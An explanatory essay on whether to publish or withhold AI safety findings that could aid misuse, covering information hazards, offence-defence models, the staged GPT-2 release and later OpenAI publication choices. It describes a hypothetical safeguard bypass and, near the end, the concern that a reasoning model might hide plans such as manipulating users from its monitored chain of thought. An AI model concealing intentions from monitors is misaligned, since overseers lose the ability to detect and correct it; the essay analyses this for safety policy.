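# Sharing or withholding AI safety findings that could also help misuse

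## Why preventing accidents favours openness and preventing misuse favours secrecy

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. It produces descriptions of failures, tests for dangerous abilities, records of incidents and methods for looking inside a model. Researchers mostly share these as other scientists share results. But some findings would also help someone who wants to do harm, because a careful account of how a model's safeguards fail also serves as instructions for making them fail. Whoever holds such a finding has to decide how much of it to release, to whom, and when. AI companies, non-profit safety organisations, independent researchers and governments all make these decisions, mostly without a common rule, and outsiders often cannot check them.

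### Accidents and misuse

Writers on AI risk usually sort the harms into accidents and misuse. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, as when a self-driving car misreads the road or a system pursues goals its developers did not want. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for instance by cloning an executive's voice to trick a company out of money. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that the two concerns lead to very different remedies. People who worry about misuse talk about keeping powerful capabilities away from bad actors and reviewing papers before publication, while those who worry about accidents want systems that humans can understand and that do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

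One of their examples shows how much the details of an accident can matter. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. A rival developer who knew only that the car had crashed might well have tried to improve its own cars' cameras.

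Some harms don't fit neatly into either category. On the online forum LessWrong, the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) prompted a discussion of harm through negligence, which nobody intends but which the word "accident" seems to excuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. For decisions about disclosure, negligence belongs with accidents, because a careless developer could use the finding to repair the flaw and has no wish to exploit it.

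Suppose a researcher discovers that requests of a certain form get past a chatbot's safeguards nine times in ten. She records the exact inputs, the model version, the settings, and the number of successes and failures.

The developer needs all of that because its engineers must reproduce the failure to trace its cause and confirm a repair. Other developers need it to check whether their own models fail in the same way. Independent researchers need it to test the repair, since the developer may have blocked only the reported inputs, and similar ones may still work. The finding is also relevant to accidents, because an ordinary user may trigger the same failure unintentionally, and because the developer has learned that its training controls the model less well than it thought.

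An attacker needs the same inputs, model version and settings from a report as a defender does. The attacker can also use the success rate to judge whether an attack is worth trying, so no part of the report is useful only to defenders.

Safety claims also depend on outside checking more than most AI claims do. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that an ordinary AI paper shows that a system can do something, whereas a safety paper has to show that a system will not do something even when people try to make it. A score of 99.9% is not very informative for this purpose because the danger is in the other 0.1%. Such a claim becomes believable after hostile outsiders have tried and failed to disprove it, which they need the materials to do. Navaie looked for this kind of checking in ten papers on alignment (making capable AI systems behave compatibly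 with human values). None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study, in which outsiders deliberately try to make the system fail. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks reaches 27.8%. Still, the practice does not look common, and withholding the materials makes it harder.

### Information hazards

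*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave this subject much of its vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues the ways knowledge can cause harm but does not try to estimate how common those harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

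The types of hazard that matter for safety findings are data, idea and attention hazards. A data hazard lies in specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. A capable team may need only the idea that fission could power a bomb, and sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can exist even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, most of them poor, and an expert who warns loudly about the best one spares them the work of finding it.

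In the chatbot case, the exact inputs are a data hazard and the general form of the requests is an idea hazard. Blacking out the inputs removes the data but leaves the idea. If the trick was already on a public forum, unnoticed among hundreds of others, a famous laboratory creates an attention hazard by writing about it.

Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, in his opinion a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since the benefits of information can so far outweigh its harms.

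### Weighing attackers against defenders

Bostrom's catalogue describes what might go wrong with a publication, but not how to decide whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) addressed that decision in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019. They ask only whether publishing a piece of research will cause more misuse than it prevents. They call this the offence-defence balance of the knowledge.

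The harm from publishing depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, since they might discover it themselves or hear of it from other attackers. If that is likely, publication adds little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept one popular version of this argument, that some other group will soon publish the same result. Every laboratory could say that about every other, so they want the researcher to ask what decision she would like the whole field to adopt. This rule is demanding because a lone researcher does not set policy for the field, and if another group does publish soon, her silence may not hinder any attacker.

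To misuse a finding, attackers must also come across the research, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to have made it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. The insight in a paper is most useful to strong teams that had almost found it themselves. Working code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could rebuild the code from the paper. Trained weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, help people who cannot afford the training. For the chatbot failure, the zone includes people with almost no skill, because anyone can copy an input.

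The same questions apply to defenders. It matters whether they already knew about the problem or would have found it without help, and how many more people will work on a solution once they have read about it. It also matters whether the weakness is superficial or part of the system's foundations. If a fix exists, it still has to spread. The owner of one website can install a change for every visitor at once, but a fix that requires millions of people to replace their locks may never be widely adopted.

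Shevlane and Dafoe did not weigh the ordinary benefits of open science, including the chance for outsiders to hold laboratories to account. Even if publishing would help attackers more than defenders, that alone is therefore not enough reason to withhold research. They focused on deliberate harm, but in an appendix they extended their reasoning to accidents, with negligent users in place of attackers. Preventing accidents usually means fixing the technology itself, which researchers can do before they publish. Accident prevention can therefore also justify a delay, if careless people would otherwise deploy a method before anybody has fixed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the paper.

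### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Much of the AI debate draws on computer security, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a program commonly warns the vendor first and tells the public a little later. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from that field, and its critics used other arguments from the field to call for full release. Shevlane and Dafoe thought software had unusual properties that AI does not share.

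Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes a flaw, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided. These conditions favour publication, but they can be far from true in other fields. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build shelters.

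Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI tends to exploit social life more than faults in code. For example, people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a useful habit that can't be patched like software. Detecting AI activity is a limited defence, because attackers can train their systems against a published detector, and a detector for cloned voices might have to listen in on ordinary phone calls. Some defenders are also large technology companies that would probably have reached the insight themselves, so publication helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

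They had AI research in general in mind, though, and a safeguard failure is more like a software bug than a cloned voice is. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can recall the copies. A repair then reaches only those who choose to install it. It is also harder to be sure that the repair has removed the whole failure and not just the known examples. It might therefore be right to publish a finding about one model but withhold the same finding about another.

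### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real finding.

Let *a* be the harm that attackers could add if they had the finding, *p* the chance that they would learn it anyway, and *d* the harm that defenders could avert with the finding but not without it. Publication changes expected harm by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *d*

The factor (1 − *p*) excludes attacks that would have happened even without publication. A negative total means that publication reduces harm overall.

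Suppose the researcher shares the finding with a restricted group instead. A share *l* of the attackers' gain leaks out, and defenders keep only a share *s* of theirs, since many of them are outside the group. The change is now

*l*(1 − *p*)*a* − *sd*

Silence counts as zero. With *a* = 10, *d* = 5, *l* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3, the results are:

| Chance that attackers learn it anyway | Publish | Share with a restricted group | Stay silent |
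|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2 | +3.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.7 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Publication is the worst choice at *p* = 0.2 and the best at *p* = 0.7. The two rows describe the same finding and differ only in the estimate of what strangers will find out for themselves. Publishing becomes better than restricted sharing at about *p* = 0.61.

The other inputs can also change which option is best. Suppose only one company could make the repair, so that a private report keeps 80% of the defensive gain (*s* = 0.8). At *p* = 0.7, restricted sharing then gives −3.7 and is easily better than publication. A software vendor is in this position, which is why it makes sense to tell the vendor first. But if *s* is 0.3 again and half of the attackers' gain leaks from the group, sharing gives +2.5 at *p* = 0.2, and the researcher should keep quiet.

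Using a single *p* also ignores differences between attackers. Commey builds a fuller model, for the release of AI models and not of findings, in which each group obtains substitutes at its own rate. If that rate is λ per year, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Release then gives the group an expected gain of *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is the usefulness of the capability. This is the (1 − *p*)*a* of the example with *p* rising over time, and the same expression applies to defenders. Suppose adversaries have a rate of 0.2, defenders have a rate of 1.5, and *q* = 1 for both. After one year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. If the rates are reversed, so are the gains, and withholding mainly holds back the defenders. Amateurs with no other route gain almost the full *q* in either case. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe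 had already objected to arguments that consider only the most capable attackers.

Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Keeping the model under the provider's control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide. Results that depend this much on the analyst's choice of ranges cannot settle a real case, and Commey presents the parameters as illustrative. The paper lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection.

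Anyone who uses the simple formula will get some of its inputs wrong. If *a* is really 20, the result for publication at *p* = 0.7 rises from −2 to +1, while the result for restricted sharing rises only from −1.2 to −0.9. A cautious researcher might take the smaller and steadier gain, especially since she can publish a restricted finding later but cannot take back a published one.

The formula also assesses each decision separately. Researchers who expect to be barred from publishing may work on something else, and the failures they would have found then remain in the systems. Bostrom described a related danger, the norm hazard, in which convenient exceptions wear down fragile habits of truthful reporting. He thought this was perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness.

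The person or organisation that wants to withhold a finding is usually the one who estimates these numbers. A company that would be embarrassed by the finding has an incentive to set *a* too high and *p* too low, and checking the arithmetic won't expose this.

### Options between full publication and silence

The researcher can publish only a summary, reporting that the failure exists, how often it occurs and how serious it is, but not how to produce it. Readers learn that a kind of safeguard is unreliable but have to take the rest on trust. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, similarly publishes its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content. The reasons given fit the framework closely: firms already sell this kind of manipulation, so *p* is high; defenders need the figures to set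 priorities, so *d* is large; and the templates would directly lower the barrier for misuse. The team is judging its own decision, however, and says only that it "may" release further material after review.

Delay keeps the finding whole and moves it in time. In coordinated disclosure, the people who can fix a flaw hear of it first and the public hears after an agreed period. The period is worth having only if defenders install the fix before attackers find the flaw on their own. If defenders deploy at a rate μ per year, attackers succeed at a rate λ, and the period lasts τ years, Commey puts the chance that defenders win the race at

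μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, exclusive access works about 11% of the time, whether it lasts a year or indefinitely. A long embargo can therefore protect very few people, even if it looks responsible.

Redaction means publishing the document with passages removed. Readers can follow the argument and see where the gaps are, though for an idea hazard the remaining text may give too much away. Vetted access means giving the full material to people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. It does the most to preserve verification, because a replicator who has seen the inputs can say publicly whether the claim holds up. But it tends to leave out small defenders without connections, which the example represents with a low *s*. A confidential channel means telling only the party that has to act, such as the developer or a government body. Little information leaks,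 but outsiders cannot find out whether the recipient did anything.

People can combine these options, and Navaie ranks most of them from least to most restrictive: fully public, public with redactions, controlled access, delayed release. Even at the most restrictive level, researchers have to publish that a restriction exists and why. To choose a level, Navaie proposes that the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert write down who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The three reviewers sign a public log, and anyone who objects can get a second review from a committee with at least half new members.

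By Bostrom's reasoning, a log entry that mentions a hidden attack shows attackers where to look. Navaie limits the entries to minimal details. For most findings the remaining risk seems acceptable, because without a log outsiders do not know that there is a decision to question.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Fear of misuse is only one motive for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell it from the others because they see only that something was withheld. A company may hide a training method so that rivals can't copy it, or hide the record of a failure to avoid a lawsuit or bad press. In Bostrom's terms, an enemy hazard is information that makes an enemy more dangerous, a competitiveness hazard is information that strengthens a competitor (the loss of trade secrets is a special case), and an embarrassment hazard is information that threatens a reputation. Only the enemy hazard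 is about misuse. Bostrom added that policies of restricting information have often served special interests.

Commey describes a company's economic incentive to control access to its model. Control protects subscription revenue, users' dependence and the flow of usage data, whether or not it improves security. A company that collects these gains but does not bear the losses of the defenders it shuts out may restrict access more than is good for society. A company that wants its model to become the industry standard may instead release it too freely, while third parties bear the harm from misuse. A company's praise of its own openness therefore deserves the same suspicion as its warnings about the dangers of release.

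Some good reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with misuse. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. After the committee began to publish detailed transcripts, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Engineers describing a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, may be just as guarded if they expect the press to publish their words. In that situation preventing accidents calls for some confidentiality, although it generally favours openness.

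Outsiders can look for signs that a passage is being withheld for fear of misuse and not to protect a trade secret. Whoever withholds it should be able to say who would do what with it. The restriction should cover only that passage, and it should loosen once a fix is in place or the method is common knowledge, whereas a trade secret is worth keeping for as long as it stays secret. Fear of misuse is also a poor reason to refuse a vetted outsider with no commercial stake. Navaie's ladder uses the same four rungs for misuse and commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell the motive from the rung alone. They should be able to tell from the written justification, because a trade secret has no attacker to name in the first box.

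The disabled brake at Uber is an easy case because knowing about it would not have helped attackers, while it embarrassed the company and was useful to other makers of self-driving cars. The invented chatbot failure is harder, and probably more typical of safety findings. Its exact inputs would help attackers, and its success rate of nine in ten would embarrass the developer. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the inputs, but a developer that also cites it to withhold the success rate is using it as an excuse to avoid embarrassment.

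## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The case that prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a headline or an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, with worse results on technical ones. The model sometimes made factual mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

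OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that AI researchers would have more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

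OpenAI withheld a model, which is a capability rather than a safety finding. But over the next nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it, and they had to decide whether to publish those findings too.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions of the model and study the effects of each one between releases. Meanwhile it would share the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

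| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, a detector for GPT-2 text, a description of the model's known biases |

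Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised them, so both sets of figures appear in writing about the case.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build and publish a similar model, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone was visibly misusing the small model. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. In the earlier formula, *p* was therefore high for that size and lower for the full model, which is a sensible reason to release only the smaller one.

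A staged release also depends on the unreleased versions staying private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, as a disinformation team would, so unedited output would probably have been found credible less often. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in August, it wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language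 models.

The Cornell team later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of ten. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model.

A weakness of this reasoning is that the 774-million version was the natural comparison only because OpenAI had already released it. The gain over the 355-million version is 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A laboratory could release a long series of models this way, each only slightly more convincing than the last, without any single step looking worrying. The survey also missed part of OpenAI's original concern, deception at scale, because ratings of single articles don't measure how cheaply someone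 can produce a million of them.

GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90 percents and did worse if someone had fine-tuned the generator (trained it further on a particular kind of text). By November, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output.

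Even if a detector catches 95% of machine-written text, most of the posts it flags can be human when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that the detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human posts (a rate assumed for illustration). It then flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of text, it would flag about 100 machine posts and 10 human ones. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone and would need to be combined with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

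OpenAI chose to publish the detector even though it acknowledged that adversaries could use it to learn how to avoid detection.

Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had. When OpenAI looked for actual misuse, it found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for misuse and no instances of it. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat.

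### The objections

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at Nvidia, called the February decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. She told The Verge that it put academics at a big disadvantage, because most could not afford to train such a model and so could not replicate the work. Other critics said that openness matters even more for potentially harmful research, because it lets outsiders look for faults and develop countermeasures.

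Anandkumar also thought the policy would not stop the people it was meant to stop, because a state that runs online propaganda campaigns could easily pay for the computing power to train a similar model. This is a good point about states, but a small-time spammer could not have trained GPT-2 and might have used it if it were available to download.

Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told The Verge that poor writing rarely holds back fake news, much of which people make by copying and pasting from other stories. He also said that spam filters look at signals besides the text, such as the sender's IP address and recent activity, so fluent prose would not help a spammer much. If Anandkumar and Rao were both right, few attackers would have both needed OpenAI's copy of GPT-2 and had much use for it.

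The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This is a reason to expect new kinds of misuse that Rao's experience of existing spam would not cover, but nobody had shown that such misuse would happen. Rao complained that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI published the studies of credibility and detection only after making the decision.

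Critics also objected to the press coverage. OpenAI had let selected journalists try the model before the announcement, and one headline claimed the system was so powerful it had to be locked up for the good of humanity. Rao blamed the story OpenAI had given reporters, and Anandkumar thought the attention was unhealthy for the field and the public. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Whatever its intent, OpenAI had shown anyone looking for a way to automate propaganda where to start, creating what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

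Miles Brundage, who studied the social effects of AI at OpenAI, answered many of these points. He said OpenAI had told journalists about the model's failures and was considering letting more people test it. He stressed that a full release would be irreversible. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between what GPT-2 could do and what later systems might do.

Much of OpenAI's case rested on those later systems. It had written in its Charter, its statement of principles, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. It now argued that the AI community would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish, and it wanted to try one out before the need was urgent. This is a fair reply to Rao, because people can practise a precaution before they need it. But if the purpose was practice, no discovery about GPT-2 itself could show that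 withholding it was a mistake. The policy also left academics without the model for months, and people who decided that the first warning was exaggerated might ignore the next one.

Some of the criticism was not hostile. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out a case for release because the author thought that side had received little careful attention. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

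### Replications and the Grover model

Other organisations voluntarily followed OpenAI's example for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, had adopted a similar staged approach. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, noting that this matched its rivals' public versions. OpenAI found the coordination awkward because it meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact.

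Before OpenAI released its full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained their own model of that size at Brown University and put the weights online. The largest version OpenAI had released by then had 774 million parameters. The Brown team observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. AVID (2023), a database of flaws in AI systems, notes that the team worked from information OpenAI had published and from open-source materials, and concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

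Connor Leahy also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that this took about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. He then reported in an *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original in tests, although it was identical in most technical details. Following the same method did not guarantee the same performance, so the delay probably did hinder some groups. But once the Brown team had published its weights, people who could not train a model themselves could use that one.

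Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were worried about the same threat but drew a different conclusion. They built Grover, a GPT-2-style model that wrote fake news, and argued that a model that can write such text is also the best tool for detecting it, so releasing a strong generator is a defence. They still withheld the largest versions when they revealed Grover in May. Their research had found that Grover's articles could be more plausible than propaganda written by humans. OpenAI listed them among the groups that had adopted a staged approach like its own.

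OpenAI's later results partly support Grover's makers. In November OpenAI reported that training a detector on the output of larger models made it more accurate and robust, and said it was releasing the full model partly to help detection. Withholding the model had therefore made it harder to build good detectors. OpenAI had eased this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts for each model size and sampling setting, which let people build detectors without having the generator. But the samples did not include text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and researchers needed the model itself to produce it. Partners at the University of Texas at Austin, who had access to the model, were studying how detectable such text was.

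### What the absence of visible misuse can show

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found almost none. The delay may have kept the model away from people who would have abused it, or few people may have wanted to abuse it. Either explanation would make it likely that OpenAI would find little misuse over the nine months. If both make it equally likely, the finding gives no reason to favor one over the other.

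If the delay had been holding misuse back, misuse should have risen after the full release, when anybody could download the model. If the danger was small, misuse should have stayed low. Suppose the probability of a quiet year after November was 30% in the first case and 90% in the second. Observing a quiet year would then move an undecided person from 50% to 75% confidence that the danger was small. Someone would have had to count cases of abuse by the same method before and after 5 November, and check which defences websites had installed in the meantime, because the delay could have worked by giving defenders time to prepare. This last possibility does not look very likely, since the best detector was only about 95% accurate.

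OpenAI published its finding about misuse on the same day as the full model, so the finding could not cover the period after the release, which mattered most. The months before that release, in November, offer limited evidence. From August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, whose text people found almost as credible as the full model's, and the Brown team's full-sized copy was also public before OpenAI's. If criminals had been waiting for a model of this quality, some might have started then. This makes it less convincing to credit OpenAI's last few months of withholding for the lack of observed misuse. But a few months is a short time to build a criminal business, and OpenAI could have missed one. There is also little evidence here about February to August, when the public versions were weaker.

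People involved in the release still disagree about it. In March 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had left the company, replied that no part of the decision depended on that belief. In comments that Nolan reported, Brundage said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the company was now setting a standard under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop it from releasing models.

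The original announcement favours Brundage's account of the motive. In it, OpenAI wrote about fake news, spam and publication norms, and did not mention a sudden leap. The lack of observed misuse does not show that the caution was foolish, since OpenAI did not have that evidence in February 2019. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement and later joined Anthropic, as saying that the risks people forecast do tend to arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison adds that by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train, so withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed access to such a model.

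OpenAI consulted outside experts during the staged release, but it set the dates, chose the partners and judged whether the partners' results justified the next release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that when a developer controls access in this way, outside auditors may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. The paper proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. A board with a longer mandate could also have kept counting cases of misuse after November, when OpenAI had no more GPT-2 releases to decide on.

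## How OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic changed what they publish

OpenAI disclosed the number of parameters in every version of GPT-2, including the versions it was still withholding. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it let customers use the model but declined to disclose its size, training data or the computing power used to train it. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also withhold much of what they know about building models.

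Defenders of these changes often say the companies have closed only their capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks, and kept their safety research open. Critics reply that the companies cite misuse to hide commercial motives for secrecy. The companies' own documents are a good test of both claims, because a company hiding a commercial motive would presumably not write it down.

### OpenAI's founding promise and its Charter

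When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself, it wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It was a non-profit, and it argued that not needing to make money left it free to focus on benefiting people. Its promise of openness thus depended partly on its funding. An early mission statement, written when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, also described publishing at the top machine learning conferences and releasing software tools.

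OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish but did not require it, and it may have had a reservation about safety from the start. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's announcement, which expressed the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends with "as possible". The sentence is about access to AI rather than research papers, so the difference in wording says little about OpenAI's publication policy.

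In its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It later cited this forecast when it withheld GPT-2. In the same sentence of the Charter, OpenAI expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, which is close to what the companies' defenders now claim has happened. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less. It also does not explain whether "safety" means preventing accidents or preventing misuse, or whose security was at stake.

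Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone who believes this can sincerely regard a trade secret that protects OpenAI's lead as a safety measure. But OpenAI also promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Until then, it would often have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy.

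### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included exam results, known limitations and a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. It left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for all these omissions together, so readers could not tell which reason applied to which item.

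Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help a scammer. Using that fact would take a large data centre and a team able to train a similar model, so Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" would consist mostly of rival companies and some governments. The most relevant safety concern is that more groups would build powerful models sooner and with less care. This concern could be real, but a company acting on it would withhold the same information as a company protecting its lead.

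The omissions also made OpenAI's safety-relevant claims harder to check. One such claim was that OpenAI could predict a model's performance before training it, which would give a developer time to prepare for dangerous abilities. OpenAI fitted the following curve to much smaller models:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and *C* is the computing power used in training. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the fit, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. The small models used no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. On the published chart, OpenAI set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and scaled the other values to match, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much computing power OpenAI had used.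 They also could not repeat the measurement, because the test text came from OpenAI's internal code.

A model that has seen a test question in its training data may remember the answer. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, in GPT-4's training data, so it excluded BIG-bench from its reported results. This was the right decision, but outsiders could not have run the same check without access to the training data.

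OpenAI said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This vetted access would address most of the safety concern, but OpenAI would still choose the advisers and decide whether to follow their advice.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see only a model-generated summary of this reasoning, citing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

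OpenAI did not include misuse on this list, although it could have argued that a model might work through dangerous details in its reasoning and then leave them out of its answer. It came closest to this argument when it wrote that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, apparently meaning reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies.

The monitoring argument is about accidents. OpenAI hoped to read the model's reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. If it trained the model to write only acceptable reasoning, the model might learn to keep bad plans out of the text without giving them up. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid that training. Without it, the reasoning may contain things that a company does not want customers to read, so OpenAI hid the reasoning from them.

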